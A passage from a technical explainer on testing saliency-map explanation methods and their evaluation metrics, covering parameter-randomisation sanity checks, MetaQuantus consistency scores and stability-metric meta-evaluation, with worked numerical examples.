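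One was to ignore the signs of the attributions. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero as the network became random. The other was to include the black pixels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the weights are. About 80% of an MNIST image is black, so any two heatmaps agree on most of the picture. If a share $q$ of the pixels is zero in both heatmaps and the other values are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is about

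$$\rho=\frac{3q}{3q+(1-q)^2}.$$

For $q=0.8$ this gives 0.98, so two networks with nothing in common would appear to have nearly identical explanations.

Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels but still ignored the signs. The correlation fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, but levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the image itself, because Integrated Gradients multiplies an average slope by the pixel's brightness, which is the same for both networks. Multiplying the images by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.42, so unrelated networks should also give about 0.4.

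They also noted that the usual way of displaying heatmaps hides changes in the size of the attributions. The attributions add up to the difference between the class score for the image and the class score for the baseline. As the network became random, the score for the original label fell and the sum of the attributions approached zero, but each heatmap was still rescaled to full brightness.

Adebayo and colleagues responded to these concerns in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by reporting the rank correlation with and without signs. They still warned about visual inspection, because a viewer could mistake a random network's heatmap for a trained network's. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that visualisation needs more work, and they did not claim to have shown that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy. The two sides therefore disagree less about the method than about whether to test the attribution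 values or the heatmap.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) later found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. For Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation was close to zero once the last layer was random.

The choice of class matters here too. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the class scores in a "competition among labels" that sets irrelevant features to zero. With this change, input times gradient and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation pass the test, probably because a pixel's brightness multiplies the gradient of every class equally and so cannot determine which class wins.

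### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images can distort the test. In most of the original images, the object to be classified is also the most prominent thing. A trained network relies on that object, and a random network may respond to its edges, so even a faithful method could highlight the same area for both.

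Yona and Greenfeld built images with more than one object to separate these effects. One network learned to classify the shape in each image, another learned to classify the digit, and a third had random weights. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their heatmaps differed visibly from those of the random network. Since both methods passed the modified test, Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer one over the other based on such tests.

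Guided Backpropagation produced different heatmaps for networks trained on different tasks, which weakens the claim that its heatmaps don't depend on the model. But this does not make the method safe for the original task. For example, a doctor who uses a network to read X-rays gets no benefit from a method's ability to distinguish trained from random networks on other kinds of images.

### How much should a faithful heatmap change?

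The test randomises the network from the top down, so the lower layers stay intact until late in the process. Binder, Weber and colleagues argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) that a faithful explanation should therefore keep some of its structure. If the lower layers don't respond to a feature, the layers above can't make the output depend on it, so the feature should have no importance before or after the upper layers are randomised.

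For example, the network with one hidden unit computes $v\max(0,\,3x_1+4x_2)-1$, where the output weight $v$ is 1 after training. If we replace only $v$ with a random number, the gradient at $(1,2)$ is still a multiple of $(3,4)$, namely $v\,(3,4)$. With $v=-0.5$, the score is $-6.5$ and the class changes, but the gradient is $(-1.5,\,-2)$, which has the same proportions and opposite signs. If we ignore the signs and rescale, the explanation is unchanged and still correct.

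Larger networks mix many such units, but strongly active ones tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron, and every unit in one group is at least five times as active as any in the other. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, with random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. The areas of the picture that strongly activate the lower layers are therefore likely to dominate the heatmap even when all the layers above have random weights.

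Residual networks preserve even more, because their skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer and add it back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated significantly with the old ones. The heatmap hardly changed, and they showed that its unchanged part came through the skip connection. Because the network had changed only partly, a completely different explanation would have misrepresented it.

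These arguments apply to the early stages of the test, but they do not explain why Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same heatmap for the X-ray even when the network was completely random and had no trained lower layers left.

### Noisy explanations get better marks

Binder and colleagues also found a flaw in the similarity measures. For each patch, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

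where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two heatmaps within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is around zero, and the factor is small as long as $C$ is small compared with the variances. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect mark. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their success in the test may have nothing to do with sensitivity to the weights.

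To compare the randomisation test with another approach, Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covered the regions each explanation method rated most important with blurred patches, and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation clearly outperformed the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation had ranked below all three on the randomisation test.

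Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the occlusion test is imperfect, because partly blurred photographs are unlike ordinary ones and the result depends on how one alters them. But it measures something about the trained network rather than a randomised one that nobody would use. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, and object only to using the amount of change to rank methods that have already passed the randomisation test. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise presents the randomisation test as a necessary condition for any explanation method.

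### Two repaired versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test a useful metric again. Their Smooth version averages the heatmaps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. It can also randomise the network from the bottom up, so that no trained features reach the random layers.

After smoothing, the heatmaps from gradient-based methods appeared much less sensitive to the weights, while methods such as Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. This supports the suspicion that noise had made the gradient-based methods look more sensitive than they were. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise caused little of the original gap, or averaging over 50 copies left much of the noise in place.

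The Efficient version drops the comparison between heatmaps. It sorts the attributions of each heatmap into bins by value, calculates the entropy $\xi$ (a measure of how evenly they spread over the bins), and reports the relative increase after the whole network has become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the original explanation and $\hat e$ is the explanation from the random network. If 90% of the pixels in $e$ are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the pixels in $\hat e$ are spread evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful explanation should become less informative too.

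This avoids rewarding noise that was there from the start, but entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If all the importance in a heatmap moved from a bird to the sky, the entropy could stay the same and the heatmap would score zero. For a linear classifier, the gradient also scores zero if the random weights happen to have the same spread of values as the trained ones, even though the gradient has changed completely and describes both models correctly.

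Hedström, Weber and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and data set. No method was consistently best, and none reached the entropy of a fully random explanation. They concluded that all the methods perform poorly in absolute terms. That conclusion holds only if an explanation's entropy should rise with the model's, which the linear example gives some reason to doubt.

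The older test remains in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to networks that locate objects as well as classify them. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) randomises a ResNet-18 from the top down and treats the falling rank correlation as evidence that its method is sensitive to the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also randomises from the top down and reports absolute correlations, despite the earlier objections to both choices. If noise in the explanations doesn't account for it, a clear fall in similarity can still support the claim that a method is sensitive to the weights, but the size of the fall is a poor basis for comparing methods.

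### Does a random network predict a new class?

Randomising the weights does not guarantee a disruptive perturbation. If the randomised network's predictions are spread evenly over $C$ classes, it will still give the original prediction about once in $C$ times. With two classes, as in the loan example, about half of the perturbations would be minor.

A single random network's predictions may also be very unevenly distributed across the classes. If it labels every handwritten digit a 3, every image changes class except those the trained network also labelled 3, which keep their class even though the random network can no longer tell one digit from another. Averaging over several random networks would spread these chance matches more evenly over the images, but would not remove them.

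The behaviour of partly random networks is harder to predict. The ResNet-34 whose scores survived the loss of one layer may well have kept its top class for many images. Neither the original test nor its repaired versions require the class to change, so a heatmap that stays similar in the early stages may reflect an unchanged decision. Recording the class and the scores at every stage would show how much the network's behaviour had changed by the time the explanation changed.

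If a network still predicts the original class after all its parameters are randomized, the perturbation is minor under Definition 1 of Hedström and colleagues, who expect an evaluation metric's scores to remain stable after such a change. Adebayo and colleagues expect the explanation itself to change. A metric could meet both expectations by giving two different explanations similar scores. But there is little reason to require stable scores here, because the network has lost everything it learned and its prediction matches the original only by chance.

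## How are evaluation metrics tested with the two kinds of perturbation?

MetaQuantus, a framework by Hedström and colleagues, uses the same perturbations to test evaluation metrics instead of explanation methods. A metric's scores should stay stable under minor perturbations (noise resilience) and get worse under disruptive ones (adversary reactivity).

### Why two metrics can disagree

In the experiment with digits pasted onto small photographs, the gradient method came first on one faithfulness metric and last on another. The two metrics were Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel-Flipping. Both replace pixels and record how the prediction changes, but they use this information differently:

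- Faithfulness Correlation replaces random sets of pixels. It then correlates the total attribution of each set with the drop in the prediction. A high correlation is good.
- Pixel-Flipping replaces pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the prediction. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should fall steeply, so a small area is good.

Suppose a model gives an input with three features a score of 13, and replacing the features one at a time lowers the score by 10, 2 and 1. Explanation A gives the features attributions of 10, 1 and 2, while explanation B gives them 3, 2 and 1.

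| Metric | Explanation A | Explanation B | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation, one feature at a time | 0.98 | 0.91 | A |
| Pixel-Flipping | 11.5 | 10.5 | B |

Explanation A swaps the two small features but gets the sizes almost right. Explanation B has the right order but greatly understates the size of the first feature. Pixel-Flipping uses only the order, while Faithfulness Correlation also uses the relative sizes, so the metrics rank the two explanations differently even though both work as designed.

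Metrics can also disagree because one of them is unreliable. If a metric's scores change with even slight noise, its ranking of explanation methods is partly due to chance. MetaQuantus tests for this unreliability.

### The procedure

Testing a metric takes five steps:

1. Explain each test image with several explanation methods, and score every explanation with the metric.
2. Choose whether to perturb the images or the network's weights, and pick noise weak enough to be minor.
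3. Add the noise, explain the images again and score the new explanations. Repeat this $K$ times with fresh noise.
4. Do the same with noise strong enough to be disruptive.
5. Compare the new scores with the original ones.

The explanation methods and the metric's settings stay the same. Hedström and colleagues call the test that changes images the Input Perturbation Test and the one that changes weights the Model Perturbation Test. They used $K=5$ in their main experiments and ran them three times.

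Testing a metric this way takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, with 1,024 images and six explanation methods, one run of one test requires $1{,}024\times6\times5\times2=61{,}440$ new scores for a single metric. Some metrics add their own perturbations. Max-sensitivity, for example, compares each explanation with those of ten noisy copies of the image, which requires more than 600,000 extra explanations.

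Each explanation is divided by the square root of its average squared attribution before it is scored. This puts the explanation methods on a common scale, but it also removes changes in overall size. When dimming moved the linear classifier's input across the decision boundary, its input-times-gradient attributions fell from $(3,8)$ to $(0.15,\,0.40)$. After the division, both become about $(0.50,\,1.32)$. A metric that uses only the attributions, such as one that measures how concentrated they are, must therefore give the same score before and after the class changes.

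### How much noise?

Hedström and colleagues give example noise levels for both tests. *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024* (Hedström, 2024) uses different levels for the disruptive tests of a network trained on ImageNet.

| Perturbation | Kind of noise | Example in the 2023 paper | Setting in the 2024 tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, minor | Uniform, added to each value | Between $-0.001$ and $0.001$ | 0.001 |
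| Input, disruptive | Uniform, added to each value | Between 0 and 1 | 3.0 |
| Weights, minor | Gaussian with mean 1, multiplied | Spread of 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weights, disruptive | Gaussian with mean 1, multiplied | Spread of 2.0 | 0.5 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores them in steps of $1/255\approx0.004$, and the minor input noise changes each pixel by at most a quarter of a step.

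The tutorial's code labels the spread of the weight noise "std", so the paper's $\Sigma$ is more likely a standard deviation than a variance.

On that reading, the two disruptive settings for weights are very different. Lowering the standard deviation from 2.0 to 0.5 reduces sign changes from 31% to 2.3% of weights. For the linear classifier and the input $(1,2)$, it reduces class changes from 28% to 1% of draws.

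### Does the procedure check the predicted class?

Hedström and colleagues require the noisy inputs and weights to meet the definitions of minor and disruptive perturbations. However, they do not describe checking the class of each input and dropping or redrawing those that fail to meet the intended definition. The test settings in the tutorial cover only the kind and amount of noise. Some inputs in the disruptive tests may therefore have kept their class, and a few in the minor tests may have changed class.

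Quantus, the companion library that supplies the metrics, has a function that finds inputs whose predicted label changed after a perturbation. The function is an optional setting for metrics that perturb inputs as part of their own calculation, and it does not check whether the noise that MetaQuantus adds changes the label.

### Intra-consistency: did the scores shift?

The intra-consistency score (IAC) measures whether a metric's scores for a set of images shift after a perturbation. Let $\hat q$ be the list of original scores and $q'_k$ the list after the $k$-th perturbation. Then

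$$\text{IAC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(\hat q,\,q'_k),$$

where $p$ is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the change in each image's score, ranks the changes by size, and adds up the ranks of the increases and of the decreases separately. The p-value is the probability of getting sums at least as unequal as these if each change were equally likely to be up or down.

Suppose five scores change by $-0.01$, $-0.02$, $+0.03$, $-0.04$ and $+0.05$. Ranked by size, the decreases have ranks 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7, and the increases have ranks 3 and 5, which add up to 8. No split could be more even, so the p-value is 1. If all five scores fall instead, the sums are 15 and 0. Only 2 of the 32 possible patterns of increases and decreases give sums that unequal, so the p-value is $2/32\approx0.06$.

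A high p-value is good after a minor perturbation, because the scores have not shifted, but a low one is good after a disruptive perturbation, so Hedström and colleagues use $1-\text{IAC}$ in that case. In the example where all five scores fall, the metric gets 0.06 if the perturbation was minor and 0.94 if it was disruptive.

They chose this test because metrics have different scales and their raw values often mean little. But the p-value depends more on the number of images and how consistently the scores move in one direction than on the size of the change. Five scores that all fall by 0.0001 give the same p-value as five that all fall by 0.5. If ten scores all fall, the p-value drops to 0.002. A tiny but uniform shift can therefore make a metric look highly sensitive to noise.

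The p-value for a well-behaved metric also usually averages only about 0.5. If minor noise raises and lowers the scores purely at random, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 only if the scores stay exactly the same or change in an unusually balanced way.

### Inter-consistency: did the rankings hold?

The inter-consistency score (IEC) compares several explanation methods. For $N$ images and $L$ methods,

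$$\text{IEC}=\frac{1}{N\times L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L}U_{ij},$$

where $U_{ij}$ is 1 if the metric behaved as expected for image $i$ and method $j$, and 0 if it did not. After a minor perturbation, the expected behaviour is that the method keeps its rank. After a disruptive perturbation, it is that the method's score gets worse.

Take one image, three explanation methods and a metric for which higher scores are better.

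| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | |
| Original rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Score after a minor perturbation | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 | |
| Rank after a minor perturbation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Score after a disruptive perturbation | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.20 | |
| Did the score get worse? | Yes | No | Yes | 2/3 |

Only method 3 keeps its rank after the minor perturbation, so the IEC is 1/3. If method 1 had risen to 0.79 instead of 0.82, every rank would have stayed the same and the IEC would have been 1. A small difference in scores can therefore change the IEC a lot.

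A score of 1/3 is also no better than chance, because if a metric ranked three methods at random, one of them would keep its rank on average. With $L$ methods the chance level is $1/L$, or 0.33 for the three methods used on ImageNet and 0.17 for the six used on MNIST. This makes inter-consistency scores for minor perturbations hard to compare between these data sets.

The formula averages scores over the $K$ perturbations, which can hide instability. Suppose methods 1, 2 and 3 originally score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60. Methods 2 and 3 keep their scores under two minor perturbations, but method 1 scores 0.90 after one and 0.50 after the other. Each perturbation alone gives an IEC of 1/3. But method 1's average is still 0.70, so the IEC for both together is 1, the highest possible value.

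### Why disruption has a different rule

Hedström and colleagues point out that a disruptive perturbation may not change the ranking of the explanation methods, because it could damage all the explanations equally. Nobody can rule this out, because there are no correct explanations to compare with. The researchers therefore compare each method's score only with its own earlier score.

They justify expecting a lower score by considering an ideal metric, which measures an explanation's true quality. If the original score is already close to the best the explanation method can achieve, a disruption can only lower it. They acknowledge that real scores vary too much for this always to hold, and do not expect an IEC close to 1 in practice.

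Their argument also assumes that disruption makes explanations worse, which is not always true. For a linear classifier, replacing features with zeros lowers the output by exactly the sum of their input-times-gradient attributions, so Faithfulness Correlation, with zeros as its replacement values, gives this explanation a score of 1. If noise in the input or the weights changes the predicted class, the recalculated attributions still match the classifier exactly, and the score is still 1. Both scores are correct, but the metric gets an IEC of zero because its score did not fall.

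Perturbations that don't change the class also lower the IEC. Weight noise with a standard deviation of 2.0 leaves the class of $(1,2)$ unchanged in 72% of draws, so the class stays the same in all five draws about $0.72^5\approx19\%$ of the time. For inputs like this one, a metric whose score fell whenever the class changed, and only then, would get an IEC of about 0.81 instead of 1.

### One number for each metric

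The meta-consistency score (MC) is the average of the four results. Writing NR for the minor perturbations, which test noise resilience, and AR for the disruptive ones, which test adversary reactivity,

$$\text{MC}=\frac{\text{IAC}_{NR}+(1-\text{IAC}_{AR})+\text{IEC}_{NR}+\text{IEC}_{AR}}{4}.$$

For example, a metric with intra-consistency results of 0.50 and 0.94 (after the reversal) and inter-consistency results of 1/3 and 2/3 has an MC of 0.61. Hedström and colleagues calculate one MC for input noise and another for weight noise, and average the two.

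The chance level is $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of explanation methods, so the researchers checked whether the choice of methods affects the outcome. They repeated the tests with different sets of two, three and four methods on three data sets of small images. The ranges of MC scores for different metrics mostly did not overlap, so they concluded that the choice has limited influence. But the MC score can hide the effect of the number of methods, because the chance level affects only one of the score's four parts. Going from two methods to four lowers the chance level from 0.50 to 0.25, which changes the MC score by at most about 0.06 if everything else stays the same.

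### Two deliberately bad metrics

To check that the tests catch bad metrics, Hedström and colleagues built two metrics that ignore the explanations. The constant metric draws a set of scores between 0 and 1 once and returns the same set after every perturbation. The random metric draws new scores each time, from one range for the original explanations and from a higher range for the perturbed ones. The table shows the results for input noise, with the average calculated from the four scores.

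| Score (higher is better) | Constant metric | Random metric |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-consistency, minor | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| Intra-consistency, disruptive (reversed) | 0.00 | 0.983 |
| Inter-consistency, minor | 1.00 | 0.248 |
| Inter-consistency, disruptive | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average (MC) | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Adding noise to the model's weights gave almost the same results, as expected, because neither metric uses the model. The paper lists 10 perturbations for this check in one place and 5 in another, and the command in Ecosyste.ms' *metaquantus*, a copy of the code's documentation, uses 3. The difference should matter little, because the constant metric's scores never change and the random metric's two ranges are far apart.

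Minor perturbations alone are not enough to test a metric. A constant metric, which always gives the same score, would get a perfect average of 1 on them. It fails only on disruptive perturbations, which are meant to change the class, because its scores stay the same.

The random metric shows the opposite pattern on intra-consistency. Its scores change after every perturbation, so its intra-consistency is 0.983 for disruptive perturbations but only 0.015 for minor ones. Its inter-consistency for minor perturbations is 0.248, which is chance level for four explanation methods.

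Its zero for disruptive inter-consistency comes from the way it was built. Because the perturbed scores come from a higher range, they practically never fall below the original ones. The result would be different with other ranges:

| Where the random metric's perturbed scores come from | Minor IAC | Disruptive IAC (reversed) | Minor IEC | Disruptive IEC | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher range, as published | 0.015 | 0.983 | 0.248 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
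| The same range as the original scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| A lower range | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.56 |

The last two rows are expected values calculated from the formulas. A random metric that draws from a lower range would pass both disruptive tests perfectly, so those tests are not enough on their own either. It would also get a higher MC than the constant metric, although both are useless. An MC of about 0.5 is therefore no evidence that a metric measures anything, and the four separate scores are more informative than their average.

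Testing with both kinds of perturbation does not catch every bad metric. For example, a metric could return the model's probability for the originally predicted class, plus a fixed bonus for each explanation method: 0.02 for the gradient, 0.01 for Integrated Gradients and nothing for occlusion. Minor noise barely changes the probability, and the bonuses keep the ranking the same. When the class changes, the probability of the original class usually falls, so all the scores get worse. If minor noise moves the scores up and down at random, the four results would be about 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, giving an MC of almost 0.9.

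This metric would seem highly reliable even though it doesn't use the explanation. The tests classify perturbations by the model's prediction, so a metric can pass them by depending only on that prediction. Hedström and colleagues caution that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid. Adding a test that replaces the explanation with a random one, while keeping the input and weights fixed, would reveal this flaw because the metric's score would not change.

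## What have these tests found, and how should the numbers be read?

None of the ten metrics that Hedström and colleagues tested with MetaQuantus came close to the maximum score of 1. Their average scores on ImageNet ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and the lowest, for a widely used faithfulness metric, is about what random numbers would produce. However, some of the low scores result more from how MetaQuantus calculates them than from the metrics themselves.

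### The 2023 benchmark

The benchmark covered two metrics from each of five categories:

- Complexity metrics measure how concentrated an explanation is. The metric that is itself called Complexity uses the entropy of the attributions, and Sparseness uses the Gini index, a measure of inequality.
- The faithfulness metrics were Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel-Flipping.
- For localisation, Pointing-Game checks whether the most important pixel lies inside a box or mask around the object, and Relevance Mass Accuracy calculates the share of the total attribution inside it.
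- The randomisation metrics were the Model Parameter Randomisation Test and Random Logit, which compares the heatmap for the predicted class with one for another class.
- The robustness metrics were Max-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate.

The test images were 1,024 MNIST digits, 1,024 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, 384 digits pasted onto small photographs, and 206 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the ImageNet results, averaged over the tests with input noise and weight noise. For comparison, the last two rows give the expected results for the constant metric and for a random metric that always draws from the same range.

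| Metric | Intra-consistency, minor | Intra-consistency, disruptive (reversed) | Inter-consistency, minor | Inter-consistency, disruptive | Average (MC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.698 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.697 |
| Sparseness | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.636 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.615 |
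| Max-Sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.610 |
| Random Logit | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.604 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.580 |
| Complexity | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.562 |
| Pointing-Game | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.480 |
| Constant scores | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.458 |

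Hedström and colleagues describe the comparison between metrics as generally consistent across the data sets. This is true of three categories, in which Sparseness, Pixel-Flipping and the Local Lipschitz Estimate each did better than the other metric on all four data sets. In the other two categories, on ImageNet, Relevance Mass Accuracy did better than Pointing-Game and the Model Parameter Randomisation Test did better than Random Logit, but both did worse on the other three data sets. Some of the gaps are also small. On ImageNet, the gap between the two metrics in a category is more than twice the larger standard deviation only for faithfulness and randomisation.

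The most worrying result is that weak noise changed how the faithfulness metrics ranked explanation methods. Faithfulness Correlation kept 34% of the ranks on ImageNet, where chance would preserve 33%, and 18% to 20% on the other data sets, where chance would preserve 17%. Pixel-Flipping kept more, with 71% on ImageNet and about 30% elsewhere.

Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the metrics' well-known sensitivity to their settings. Another likely cause is randomness in the metrics themselves. Faithfulness Correlation picks random sets of pixels, and in this benchmark both metrics replaced pixels with random values. Unless these random choices are fixed, two runs on the same image will give different scores. Running each metric twice without any perturbation would show how much of the instability comes from this randomness rather than from the noise.

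Tuning a metric's settings may not improve its score much. Hedström and colleagues tried twelve versions of Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet, combining three kinds of replacement value with four sizes of pixel set. Replacing 102 pixels at a time with the average value scored highest, but all twelve performed similarly.

The choice of network also seems to matter little. Four localisation metrics showed a similar pattern of results on ResNet-18 and two vision transformers, and Pointing-Game did poorly on all three networks.

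### Why did localisation metrics hardly react to noisy images?

Strong noise in the images barely affected Pointing-Game. On ImageNet it scored 0.10 for disruptive intra-consistency and 0.03 for disruptive inter-consistency. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST its four scores were exactly 1, 0, 1 and 0, the same as the constant metric's. (These figures are from the second of each metric's two rows in the published tables, which fits Hedström and colleagues' description of the input test.)

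Their explanation is that the boxes are too large. If a box covers much of the picture, almost any heatmap will score well. The boxes cover about 35% of a typical MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image, and up to 64% of some.

Box size alone cannot explain why Pointing-Game did not react at all, though. If the noise had scattered the attributions at random, the most important pixel would have landed outside a box covering 35% of the image about two times in three, and Pointing-Game would have dropped sharply. Scores of exactly 0 mean that the result changed for practically no image, so the most important pixel must almost always have stayed inside the box or stayed outside it.

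The digits pasted onto photographs have smaller boxes, covering 25% of the image, and Hedström and colleagues cite the higher scores on this data set as support. For Relevance Mass Accuracy, the two disruptive scores on the input test rose from 0.07 and 0.05 on MNIST to 0.31 and 0.22. For Pointing-Game, the same two scores stayed at 0.01 and 0.00, and its improvement came from the test with noisy weights.

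There are at least two other possible reasons. The noise may have left many images in their original class, so there was no class change for the metric to detect. Or the class may have changed while the heatmap stayed on the object. That could be correct, because MetaQuantus explains the originally predicted class both before and after the perturbation. If the network now classifies a noisy 7 as a 1, the evidence for a 7 is still in the digit. Counting how many images changed class would help separate these possibilities.

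### What counts as a good score?

A perfect average of 1 is a misleading standard for these metrics for three reasons. All three follow from the metrics' formulas, but Hedström and colleagues do not discuss them.

A useless metric can still score well above zero. The constant metric averages 0.5, and Faithfulness Correlation does no better on ImageNet, where it averages 0.480. Its four separate scores there, 0.51, 0.57, 0.34 and 0.51, are also very close to those expected from random numbers. On the other data sets it averaged between 0.53 and 0.56, well above the 0.42 that random numbers would get with six explanation methods. Its scores on those data sets therefore carry some information, but not enough to rank the methods reliably.

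A good metric doesn't score 1 either, because its minor intra-consistency averages only about 0.5 if weak noise shifts its scores at random. This is what most of the ImageNet results look like. Of the 20 scores (ten metrics, each with input and weight noise), 15 lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A metric of this kind with perfect scores on the other three measures would average

$$\frac{0.5+1+1+1}{4}=0.875.$$

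On ImageNet, the useful range is therefore from about 0.46 to 0.875, and Pixel-Flipping's 0.698 is a little over halfway up.

Minor intra-consistency also depends on the number of images. Suppose weak noise raises 60% of the scores and lowers 40%, and the size of a change is unrelated to its direction. The typical p-value is then about 0.22 with 50 images, 0.013 with 206 and 0.00000003 with 1,024. The metric is equally steady in all three cases, but its minor intra-consistency falls from mediocre to almost zero.

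This probably explains the odd results for Complexity. Its minor intra-consistency on ImageNet was 0.170 on one test and 0.221 on the other, by far the lowest of any metric, yet it ranked the explanation methods in the same order every time. On MNIST, with more images, one of the two scores was only 0.009, and the order again never changed. Weak noise may spread the attributions slightly more evenly in most images, which would slightly raise nearly all the entropies. MetaQuantus gives a very low score for such a shift, even though it doesn't affect how the explanation methods compare.

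More images have the opposite effect on the disruptive tests, where a low p-value is good. Faithfulness Correlation scored 0.57 for disruptive intra-consistency on ImageNet and between 0.86 and 0.99 on the larger sets of images. The networks and images also differ, so sample size may not fully explain the gap. Still, intra-consistency scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of images. Reporting the typical size of the shift next to the p-value would make the scores easier to interpret.

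### Stability metrics and the problem of units

Max-Sensitivity's scores changed in the wrong direction when strong noise was added to the images. On ImageNet its disruptive intra-consistency was 1.00, so the scores clearly shifted, but its inter-consistency was 0.02, which means that in 98% of cases it rated the explanations of noisy images no less stable than those of the originals. The Local Lipschitz Estimate, a very similar measure, had an inter-consistency of 0.50. The gap was wider on MNIST, with 0.01 for Max-Sensitivity and 0.79 for the Local Lipschitz Estimate.

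The cause is probably that the two metrics divide the change in the explanation by different quantities. The Local Lipschitz Estimate divides it by the length of the change to the image. In this benchmark, Max-Sensitivity divides it by the length of the whole image vector, a step that the original definition by Yeh and colleagues does not include.

Adding positive noise makes the image vector longer. For example, if an image is 80% black (0) and 20% white (1), adding a random number between 0 and 1 to every pixel and clipping the results at 1 raises the average squared pixel value from 0.20 to 0.47, which makes the vector 53% longer. If the explanation is as unstable as before, Max-Sensitivity falls by about a third, which makes the explanation appear more stable.

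Adding noise to the weights leaves the image unchanged, so the division should not matter in that test. The two metrics scored almost the same, at 0.45 and 0.43 on ImageNet.

The same division may affect a different kind of meta-evaluation. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested Max-Sensitivity and its average-based counterpart in two situations where they argued that the right answer was known:

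- In the Perfect Explanation Test, they trained a decision tree on pictures of simple shapes over textured backgrounds. One can read off which pixels a tree used, so they treated its explanations as perfect and expected both metrics to return 0, the best possible score.
- In the Random Output Test, they replaced the explanations and the predictions with random numbers. They expected both metrics to return 1, meaning no stability at all.

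| Test | Expected | Max-Sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect explanations | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random explanations | 1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that both metrics are unreliable because the metrics gave nearly perfect scores to random explanations. The researchers attribute these scores to the restriction to nearby images. But if every explanation consists of fresh random numbers, the explanations of two nearly identical images differ as much as the explanations of any other two images.

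The expected value of 1 is also doubtful, because Max-Sensitivity has no upper limit. The paper's formula doesn't divide the distance by anything, so two independent random explanations of an image with $D$ pixels are about $\sqrt{2D}$ apart. For a 100 by 100 image, that is about 141, far above 0.011.

Dividing by the length of the image would account for the result. The length is $\sqrt D$ times the typical (root-mean-square) pixel value $m$, so the score becomes

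$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\sqrt D\,m}=\frac{\sqrt2}{m}.$$

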